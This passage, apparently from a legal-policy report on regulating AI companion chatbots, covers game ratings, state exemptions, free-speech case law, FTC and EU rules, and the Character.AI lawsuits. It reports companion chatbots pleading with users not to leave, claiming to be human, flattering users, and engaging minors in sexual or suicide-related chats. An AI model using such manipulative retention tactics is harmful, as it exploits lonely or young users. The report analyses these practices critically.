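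A few countries have also limited when or how long minors may play. Since 2021 China has allowed under-18s to play online games only from 8 to 9 pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. South Korea used to bar under-16s from online games after midnight but has abolished the rule. Time limits suit companion chatbots better than ratings do, since even a harmless conversation can take up a whole evening. But American courts may not accept them. On 27 February 2026 a judge temporarily blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day on social media for under-16s, less than two months after it took effect. The judge found that it probably violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech (Kalau (2026), in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*).

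### Rating a conversation in advance

A rater can assess a game before release because its writers have finished the dialogue. A companion chatbot generates its dialogue during the conversation, and the result depends on what the user says, what is in the system's memory and which version of the model is running. When Epic Games added an AI-voiced Darth Vader to Fortnite in May 2025, players quickly got the character to swear, and the company had to release a fix.

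Testing a sample of conversations can miss rare but unacceptable replies. If a character gives one such reply in every 10,000 messages, a tester who reads 1,000 messages has about a 90% chance of seeing none. At that rate, an app that sends a million messages a day would still produce about 100 of them.

Rating bodies already face a version of this problem in online games, where they can't predict what players will say to each other. The ESRB handles it by adding a notice that users interact. A similar notice for AI characters would be accurate, but parents would learn from it only that the most important part of the product is unrated.

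Raters could make more use of features that stay fixed, such as memory, unprompted messages, purchases and the steps needed to cancel. The three-round walk-through shows that a small team can check these without reading anyone's private chats. Rauh and colleagues also want app stores to have some way of ensuring that the services they distribute are safe. A store could require scripted tests of each new model version's dialogue and change the rating when the results changed. The rating would then describe recent behaviour, and parents would have to check it more than once.

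### The game exemptions in three states

The companion chatbot laws of California, Oregon and Washington exempt some game characters. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The table is based on the wording of the laws as given in Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| Condition | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
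| Where the bot appears | A feature of a video game | Software built into a video game | A feature of a video game, gaming system or gaming application |
| What it is limited to | Replies related to the game | Interaction with the game's features | Replies related to the game, system or application |
| Mental health, self-harm and sexually explicit conduct | It "cannot discuss" them | It "does not respond to input" on them | It "cannot discuss" them |
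| Other unrelated topics | It cannot maintain a dialogue on them | It does not respond to input on them | It cannot maintain a dialogue on them |

Suppose a fantasy game has an innkeeper run by a language model, and a player tells her that he has been sad since his parents separated. She replies that she knows only about the roads and the dragon, and offers him a quest. She is exempt in California and Washington as long as players can't get around this restriction. Under Oregon's wording she might not be exempt, because even a polite refusal is a response to what the player typed. A court would probably not read the law so literally, but a studio that had her give the player a crisis line number could be less sure of its exemption, so the least helpful reply may be the safest one legally.

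In another version, the innkeeper asks what happened and brings it up again the next evening. She loses the exemption in all three states, though that alone doesn't make her a companion. California's definition also requires that she be able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Washington's is similar but doesn't mention social needs. Oregon's requires that she remember the player, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keep up a conversation about personal matters. An innkeeper who is kind but forgets everyone at the end of each session probably falls outside all three definitions.

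California's exemption for game bots is harder to apply when the player's sadness comes from the game. A player whose horse has died in the story is talking about the game, and ordinary grief may not be a mental health topic. But a model that can discuss that grief can usually also discuss the death of the player's real father. According to the law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the exemption covers only bots that cannot discuss anything but the game. If "cannot" means that no prompt could get around the restriction, few characters that run on language models will qualify. A more workable standard would be whether the restriction holds up under reasonable testing.

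The list of forbidden topics also closes a loophole. A companion company could call its whole app a game in which conversation is the gameplay, and argue that every subject was "related to the video game". The app would still lose the exemption if its character could discuss the user's mental health.

California's bill lost some of its supporters when the Legislature exempted video games and smart speakers and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, according to a legislative analysis. An earlier version would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement, including rewards that arrive after an inconsistent number of actions, as they do on a slot machine. The enacted law covers companion chatbots that give random rewards but doesn't prohibit the rewards.

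### What *Brown* protects

The leading U.S. case on games and children is the Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The court voted seven to two to strike down a California law that banned the sale or rental of certain violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five of the seven that games have the same free-speech protection as books and films because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world.

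The majority rejected California's argument that interactive violence was different because the player takes part in it. It also refused to let legislatures create new categories of unprotected speech by weighing the value of the speech against its harm to society. The state therefore had to meet strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a law drawn narrowly to serve it. The psychological studies didn't prove that violent games made children aggressive, and the effects were small and no different from those of other media. California had not restricted Saturday morning cartoons, and the industry's voluntary ratings already helped parents who wanted to limit violent games.

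Like a game, a companion chatbot has a character, dialogue and interaction. If courts treat its output like a game's, a law that keeps minors from having emotional conversations with chatbots will face the same test. The state will then need stronger evidence about minors than researchers have produced so far.

ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* makes this argument against the ban for minors in the GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously in late April 2026. ITIF says the ban would restrict a wide range of speech and would not be content-neutral. It also objects that the bill does not allow for parental consent. But adding consent might not fix the free speech problem, because Scalia wrote in a footnote that laws requiring a parent's prior permission impose the government's authority, "subject only to a parental veto".

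Sexual content is easier for states to regulate. *Brown* left in place an older ruling that lets states keep minors from material that is obscene by the standards for children. In 2025 the Supreme Court also allowed age checks for pornography sites, as Masnick and Gellis note on the blog Techdirt. So a state could probably bar a companion chatbot from sexually explicit role-play with a fourteen-year-old, but it would have more trouble stopping the chatbot from telling the same child that it feels lonely without her.

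The narrow game exemptions may help the states defend their laws. If they had exempted every game character, a company could have asked why its chatbot needed a crisis protocol when an equally affectionate game character did not. California lost *Brown* partly because it could not justify a similar difference in treatment.

### Design, product or speech

States can reply that no person wrote the companion's messages. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *Brown* but not its reasoning, warned against assuming that a new technology is just like an older one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reports the developers' opposing view, that limits on chatbot activity would be unconstitutional.

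A more modest reply is that the law regulates a product's design, not its messages. This works well for a hidden cancel button, a daily reward or a slot machine, which a company can change without changing the ideas the character expresses, but badly for "please don't go", which is both a way to retain customers and speech. Design and messages can be hard to separate. Of the 171 humanlike features that Rauh and colleagues counted in the five apps, they traced 67 to the interface and 84 to text or images from the model, but couldn't tell how much each contributed to the other 20.

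The evidence makes this harder for legislators, because the strongest causal findings concern sycophancy, which lies in what a chatbot says. Levels and virtual currencies are easier to regulate because they are design features, but Rauh and colleagues didn't measure whether they harm anyone.

Judges have disagreed about the same distinction on social media. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law on addictive feeds for minors, calling a personalised feed a "mirror" of the user's interests, not speech (Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). That reasoning would be hard to extend to a companion, which composes new sentences instead of selecting other people's posts. Eight months earlier, a judge in Arkansas blocked a law against platform features that companies know can cause harm, finding that it prohibited too much protected speech,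 according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

Appeal courts have recently ruled for the states more often than trial judges have. MediaPost's *NetChoice Seeks To Strike Down Nebraska Parental Consent* reports that most trial judges had blocked all or part of the laws restricting minors on social media, but two appeal courts let laws in Mississippi and Florida take effect. A third sided with Ohio in June 2026.

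### Challenges to chatbot laws

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have challenged a companion chatbot statute on free speech grounds. In the closest case, xAI, the maker of Grok, sued Minnesota in July over its ban on technology that makes fake nude pictures of real people. Levy and Ortutay (2026) called the suit a potential test of how far states can regulate AI. In September a judge declined to block the ban, finding that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favour (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). He also held xAI's delay of almost three months against the company, a decision that Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises. A ruling on those grounds is weak support for a law that regulates chatbot conversation.

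Required notices may be the first part of a companion law to reach a court. The free speech organisation FIRE objects to New York's rule that companion chatbots must remind users they are talking to AI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports that a judge has already blocked a requirement to tell minors about the health effects of using a social media platform. NetChoice, the technology trade association that won that case, sued New York over its warning labels on 13 November 2026 (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026).

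A reminder that a chatbot is not human should be easier to defend in court, because it states a fact about the product and courts generally give states more room to require such disclosures from businesses. California also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. That warning is closer to the contested health claims that judges have blocked.

### The example app

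The example app doesn't qualify for the game exemption in any of the three states, because its character asks about the user's mood every day and can discuss whatever the user answers. The app has game-like features, such as levels, gifts and a daily check-in that brings users back, but neither these features nor advertising it as a game would make it exempt.

The app's 13+ rating would probably come from the company's answers to an app store's questionnaire. Those answers could describe the gifts accurately, but not everything the "trauma therapist" might say to a teenager. Loot box rules don't apply while users can see which gift they are buying. If the company started selling mystery boxes for the character, Belgium might treat them as gambling, and Australia might require a higher rating if it classified the app as a game.

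In an American court, the company would have a weak free speech argument against a rule on how it displays prices or handles cancellations, but a much better one against a law that barred teenagers from talking to the character. The subscriber who wrote the therapist's description would have an even stronger claim, because a person chose those words, but that claim wouldn't necessarily extend to the replies the model generates from them.

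## Consumer protection and data protection law

A companion chatbot company has a much weaker free speech argument when a state accuses it of misleading customers, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. Consumer law also applies to almost everything a business sells, so officials don't have to decide whether the chatbot is a health device, a social network or a game, only whether the company misled people or unfairly harmed them. European data protection law is just as general. It covers any company that handles personal information, which a chatbot must do to remember its user.

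The main federal rule in the United States is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and every state has a similar law. Unfairness and deception are separate tests, and a practice that meets either is illegal. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead or hurt anyone, so a company's stated intentions protect it far less than they do under medical device law.

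### What counts as deceptive

Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect what they buy or do. Leaving something out can be deceptive too. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

A company that advertises its companion as "safe for teenagers" is making a factual claim that matters to parents. The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for such claims before making them, so the company would need test results first. If its own tests had shown the character discussing suicide methods with users who said they were fourteen, the advertisement would be deceptive even if no teenager had come to harm. A cautious company might therefore avoid mentioning safety at all, but an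 attorney general could still argue that it had hidden a risk parents needed to know about.

A chatbot that claims to be human is an easier case, because the claim is false and the FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers. There are precedents involving dating sites. In 2014 JDI Dating agreed to pay $616,165 after the FTC accused it of using fake profiles to sell memberships, and the owner of Ashley Madison settled similar charges in 2016. A companion chatbot that told a user it was a real woman, and that she could say more if he subscribed, would be doing much the same thing. If he had asked it to play a human character, however, he would know the claim was part of the fiction.

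A plea not to leave fits the test less well. "I need you" is false when software generates it, but a court may decide that a reasonable adult wouldn't believe it, though a twelve-year-old might. Some attorneys general take a much broader view in a letter to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. The Iowa Attorney General published the letter and described it in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). It defines a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead, and expressly includes humanlike outputs. Read literally, that definition covers nearly everything a companion chatbot generates, even a greeting. The letter isn't law, and a court would still ask whom the message misled and about what.

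Rules against deception also don't cover a good part of the problem, because a user can know that a companion is software and still find it hard to stop talking to it.

### What counts as unfair

A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a danger to health or safety. A small loss can qualify if enough people suffer it. But the FTC wrote in a 1980 policy statement that emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough, which is a serious obstacle to a case about companion chatbots.

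The test works best against a company that releases a chatbot it knows to be dangerous. Suicide and self-harm are injuries to health, and a teenager can't avoid a risk that nobody has disclosed. The company would have to argue that leaving out a safeguard benefited users, perhaps by keeping the chatbot cheap or willing to discuss painful subjects. The case doesn't depend on advertising, so the company couldn't defend itself by saying it never claimed the chatbot was safe.

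When a chatbot says it is human, alleging unfairness adds little to a deception case unless the lie costs the user money. It is harder to judge whether a chatbot's plea not to leave is unfair, because the user can close the app. In its 1980 unfairness statement, the FTC recognised that a seller can obstruct free choice by exerting undue influence over highly susceptible people, and gave the example of selling fraudulent cures to cancer patients. An isolated user who has confided in a character for a year may or may not be comparable.

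The FTC would have a simpler case if a chatbot character persuaded a child to buy it gifts. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million for purchases children made in apps without their parents' consent. The FTC had charged that billing parents for these purchases was an unfair practice, and the injury was easy to calculate because the charges appeared on the parents' bills.

### Evidence on pleas not to leave

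The most detailed evidence on such pleas comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. In three sets of conversation logs, they found that between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a goodbye, and the share exceeded half in some of the longest ones. A company that wants to keep its most engaged users can therefore often tell when they are about to leave.

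The researchers then audited six popular apps. They used the language model GPT-4o to simulate a user, who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The share judged manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none.

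The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to about 31%. The abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells", but no human users took part in the audit. The audit recorded what the apps did after a short chat with a stranger, so it can't show how often an attached user gets such a reply after months of conversation.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. Each participant then had to send a goodbye message, received one of six replies at random, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated, among other things, whether the company deserved to be sued.

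| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | "Deserves to be sued" (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 17 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 16 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 31 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 20 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 17 |
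| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 37 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. Curiosity and anger explained some of the effect, but enjoyment explained none of it. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant answered a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in more than two-fifths they were polite about it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

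For an unfairness case, this is good evidence that the pleas influence people but rather poor evidence of injury. The most effective reply kept the average participant for 82 seconds, and nobody bought anything. If an app kept 100,000 users a day for 40 seconds each, they would lose about 1,100 hours between them, but a judge might reasonably ask how that differs from a television cliffhanger. The participants had also known Jessie for only 15 minutes, were being paid, and did not choose when to say goodbye.

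People objected most to the message in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, but even its average rating was well below the midpoint of the scale. They were no more willing to see the company sued over the "one more thing" message than over a neutral goodbye, although they recognised it as more manipulative. A regulator that relied on complaints would probably hear about the crude pleas but miss the "one more thing" message, which worked best.

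Flourish's result helps on the question of benefits because it shows that a company can offer a chatbot companion without such pleas. A company could answer that users want more passion from a romantic character than from a wellness app. The companies behind PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI might also blame the users who wrote the characters. Replika's maker would find that much harder to argue, since it supplies the companion itself.

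### The FTC's inquiries

The best evidence of injury is probably in the companies' own records, such as tests of whether a plea leads to more subscriptions. The FTC has asked for some of them. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, design and approve characters, test for harm to children, enforce age limits and handle information from conversations.

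Character Technologies was the only one of the seven that was mainly a companion business. The FTC could choose such a broad group because section 6(b) of its statute lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. By early December 2026, it appeared to have published no findings from these orders and brought no case based on them. Such studies can take so long that every model examined would be obsolete by the end. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

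Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the FTC opened a separate investigation in summer 2026 to find out whether AI companies had broken the FTC Act. In mid-October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Such an investigation can end in a lawsuit, so these subpoenas are a more serious step than a request for information for a study. But the investigation's known subjects are general safety and privacy, and the FTC hasn't said that it covers emotional dependence.

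Outsiders have asked the FTC to act on companion chatbots directly. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) mentions a 67-page complaint, but the FTC doesn't have to open a case in response. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5, though it can order the company to change its conduct and seek penalties if the company later disobeys. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also took away its quickest way of recovering customers' money.

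No American consumer authority appears to have obtained a final order against a company whose main product is a companion chatbot, though Kentucky has sued the maker of Character.AI.

### The states against OpenAI

State attorneys general began with warnings. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to a dozen AI companies about sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). The recipients included the makers of Chai, Nomi and Replika. But when states began suing in large numbers, they sued the maker of a general-purpose chatbot.

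The Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Other states had already begun a joint inquiry that covered whether ChatGPT's design encourages excessive use, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week.

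The states' main claim is that OpenAI deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe while hurrying its safety testing, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes described her case in the same terms in her office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa, in its petition, also faults OpenAI for inadequate warnings and restrictions, particularly for minors, and cites suits by parents whose children died.

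Other allegations describe ChatGPT much as critics describe companions. The states accuse OpenAI of designing it to be too agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends, as WGAU's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports. The eight courts can consider these claims without first deciding whether ChatGPT is a companion. That is an advantage over medical device law and Britain's online safety rules, which are hard to apply to a general assistant that people also confide in.

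Simulated compassion is hard to challenge as deception. The states would have to show that a warm tone led reasonable people to believe something false, and most users know that ChatGPT is an AI. A safety claim is easier to test because the states can compare it with OpenAI's internal records. An unfairness claim would not require proof of a false belief, but it would require proof of substantial injury. The deaths that Iowa cites would meet that requirement if the state could show that ChatGPT helped to cause them.

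OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, requires a parent's permission for under-18s, and has parental controls, break reminders and extra protections for teenagers. It also says teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. OpenAI's own study with the MIT Media Lab found a small group of emotionally involved users, and an average gives little information about them.

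The eight states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change ChatGPT. Xinhua reports that some of the demands would also restrict the development of self-improving AI until the company can show that such AI is aligned with human values, which seems to have little to do with what consumers were told or sold. Florida's requests are more conventional. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the state wants OpenAI to stop claiming that ChatGPT is safe, and it wants a ban on collecting minors' data without notice, parental consent and a way to opt out.

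Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in late October, alleging, among other things, that the chatbot is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). By early December, no court appeared to have ruled on the merits of any of these state suits.

### Italy and Replika

Italy has used data protection law against a companion chatbot. On 2 February 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Since Replika can't hold a conversation without processing data, the order amounted to a ban.

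The Garante relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a company to have a recognised legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a contract, and to explain clearly what it does with the data. Replika had no working age check. It asked new users for a name, an email address and their gender, and it didn't block those who said they were minors. The Garante found that a contract couldn't justify processing children's data, because children can't validly make such a contract under Italian law. It also cited sexually inappropriate replies and the risks to emotionally fragile people.

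In April 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, followed its block of Replika with a €5 million fine against Luka, the company behind the chatbot. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data by the time of the block, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no age checks although it claimed to exclude minors. It also found the checks Luka added later deficient. Luka could challenge the decision in an Italian court, but no ruling on such a challenge appears to be public. The Garante also opened a second inquiry, into how Luka trains the model behind Replika.

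No other regulator has put a companion chatbot under so much pressure so quickly as the Garante. It didn't need to define a companion, prove that anybody had become dependent or wait for a trial. It could act alone because Luka had no office in the EU. If Luka had had one, the authority in that country would normally have taken the lead.

The breaches Luka was punished for had little to do with companionship. A weather app with the same privacy policy and no age check could have broken many of the same rules. If Luka had written a better policy, found a valid legal basis for processing personal data and kept children out, it could have kept offering adults a chatbot partner that pleads with them to stay.

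Regulators could apply the GDPR more broadly than the Garante did. Companion users disclose a great deal about their health and sex lives, and the GDPR gives this information special protection, so a company usually needs explicit consent to use it. The GDPR also bars companies from collecting more data than their purpose requires, which is hard to reconcile with a product meant to remember everything. A regulator could use that rule to limit a companion's memory, though users might well object, because the memory is much of what they are paying for.

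### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. The provider of an app marketed as an "AI friend" could argue that it needs no notice. Users need the notice more when the character has a human face and an invented childhood, but a single notice on the first day won't do much for someone who has been talking to that character for a year.

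Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these distort people's behaviour, seriously impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the company did not intend to distort people's behaviour. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

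The pleas to stay that De Freitas and colleagues tested might count as manipulative techniques, and they kept people chatting who had meant to leave. But a regulator would also have to prove significant harm, and an extra minute of chat isn't enough. Proving such harm would take evidence about long-term users, which nobody has yet published.

A related ban protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. It clearly covers a chatbot that exploits children. Loneliness isn't on the list, so regulators would have to argue that an isolated person is in a particular "social situation".

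Whether companions should count as high-risk under the Act is disputed. High-risk systems need risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, whereas most companions have to meet only the notice requirement and the general bans. Apart from the medical device route, a companion can become high-risk through emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. An app could therefore be high-risk if it detects sadness in a user's tone of voice, but not if it detects it only in typed messages.

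Treating every companion chatbot as high-risk would probably require a new law. The European Commission can add high-risk uses only in areas the AI Act already names, such as education, employment and policing, and companionship isn't one of them. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media in a non-binding resolution.

### The planned Digital Fairness Act

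EU consumer law already forbids companies to use undue influence to get a consumer to make a decision about a product. The Commission's guidance defines such decisions broadly enough to include continuing to use a service. A company whose chatbot pleads with users not to leave could therefore break the law even if they never spend any money. This makes the EU rule a better fit for companion chatbots than the American test of substantial injury, but national authorities have rarely applied it to them.

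The Commission wants to make these rules more specific through a Digital Fairness Act. It reviewed consumer law in 2024, found gaps in the rules on dark patterns, addictive design, virtual currencies and subscriptions, and held a public consultation in 2025. In its work programme, it scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, and companies will get time to comply, so the act is unlikely to apply before the end of the decade.

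A specific ban could settle questions that now depend on a regulator's judgement. If the law forbade chatbots to discourage users from ending a conversation, a company would know before launch what it had to change, and an authority could check by sending the chatbot goodbye messages, as De Freitas and colleagues did. But the drafters would have to decide which chatbots the ban covered and what counted as discouragement, since a reminder such as "Before you go, did you take your medicine?" also delays the user.

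### How well general law works

Officials have applied general law to both Replika and ChatGPT more readily than any other existing regime. A company can't escape it by removing a feature for sharing characters or replacing "depression" with "stress" in its advertisements. Officials can also use it while legislators debate new laws. Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, because members had submitted more than 150 AI bills and most hadn't had a committee vote.

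Kobach also said that the harms had already occurred, which is usually the case when a consumer authority sues. Lawsuits can also be slow. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, nearly three years after the first large group of states sued.

That settlement binds only Meta, which promptly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, has also called for policies that cover "the entire AI industry", not just one company. Both companies have an interest in saying so, but their argument is reasonable. If a court ordered OpenAI to make ChatGPT less affectionate, users who wanted affection could go to Talkie, whose characters tried to keep the user from leaving in more than half of the audited goodbyes. Attorneys general with limited staff will tend to sue the largest company, but the most manipulative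 companions may come from much smaller ones.

The vagueness of general law is a problem mainly for honest companies. A developer can learn from section 5 of the FTC Act that unfair practices are illegal, but not whether a chatbot character may tell users it missed them. The FTC could reduce this uncertainty without new legislation by publishing what it learned from its 2025 orders, with examples of messages it considers unfair. Until it does, general law will be most useful against false claims and missing age checks, which regulators can prove from documents, and is much less certain to work against users' dependence on chatbots.

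### The example app

The words "feel calmer" keep the example app outside FDA regulation, but the FTC still requires the company to have a reasonable basis for promising that benefit. In 2016 the maker of the brain-training app Lumosity paid $2 million to settle FTC charges that it had advertised mental benefits without the science to support them. "Feel calmer" is vaguer, and the company could argue that it is ordinary sales talk. A claim that the app "reduces stress in two weeks" would be much riskier without a good trial.

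The company would face greater legal risk if its character claimed to be human when a subscriber sincerely asked, or pressed a thirteen-year-old to buy it a gift. If the character only pleaded with adults to stay a little longer, an American regulator would probably struggle to prove substantial injury. Promoting the "trauma therapist" on the home page could itself be deceptive, because a subscriber might reasonably infer that the company had checked the character's expertise.

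In the EU, the app would have to identify itself as an AI by the first conversation, but it wouldn't be high-risk as long as subscribers typed in their moods. The company would have more to do under data protection law. A daily mood record may well count as health data, so the company should get explicit consent for it. Asking users to type in a date of birth would also be a weak defence if the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked how the app keeps younger children out.

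## The case of Character.AI

In less than two years, plaintiffs and regulators applied several of these legal categories to Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. A bereaved mother sued it over a defective product, Kentucky sued over deceptive practices and children's data, and Pennsylvania sued over unlicensed medical practice, while Australia's regulator questioned it under online safety law. The company repeatedly changed its product, then filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. No court appears to have reached a final judgment on any of these claims by then.

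### What Megan Garcia alleged

Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024, eight months after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) repeats her allegations. Sewell began using Character.AI at 14, and within a month or two his parents noticed he had become withdrawn. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. He exchanged sexual messages with chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without one of them, "Dany". He told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, and its last reply reached him seconds before he died.

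Garcia also sued the company's founders and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired the founders in August 2024. She claimed, among other things, that the app was a defective product and that the company had failed to warn users and parents and had deceived consumers. Chat logs can prove what the chatbot wrote to Sewell but not whether he would have lived without it, which a jury would have had to decide.

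### The ruling of May 2025

Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for an injury caused by a defect in its product, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. Courts developed this law for physical goods and have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to the publisher of a mushroom guide, although two readers had fallen gravely ill after relying on the book. Character Technologies similarly argued that it provided a service and Garcia was really complaining about words.

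On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of an age check, but not for those about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The harmful conversations still mattered because Garcia alleged that the defects had made them possible.

This distinction works well for a missing age check. It is harder to apply to a model that its maker has trained to be affectionate, because the training is a design decision but the affection reaches the user as words. Conway didn't have to resolve this so early in the case.

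The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway let it rely on its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. The company had compared chatbots with other media that courts protect, and she wanted it to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. She left the question open, and the company could have raised it again later.

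A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway didn't decide whether the app was defective or whether a defect contributed to Sewell's death. She also didn't rule on Section 230, because the company hadn't relied on it in its motion. Other courts may find her reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

In June the company asked for permission to appeal immediately on users' speech rights, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). No appeal court appears to have answered that question. In January 2026 the company and Google told the court they had agreed to settle with Garcia, and they reached similar agreements with other families. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) dates the dismissal of Garcia's case to October 2026.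 The settlement closed the case without a trial, though other plaintiffs can still cite Conway's order.

### Kentucky's suit

Several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued. They identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). These are investigators' conclusions, and no judge has confirmed them.

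On 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed a five-count complaint in state court against Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied how companions respond to goodbyes).

| Count | What Kentucky alleges | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company presented Character.AI as safe although it knew of harmful chats with minors | Consumer protection act |
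| 2 | It used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model and earn subscription revenue | Consumer protection act |
| 3 | It processes data from children under 13 without verified parental consent | Data protection act, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| 4 | It kept children's chats without parental consent or sufficient security | Privacy statutes and the state constitution |
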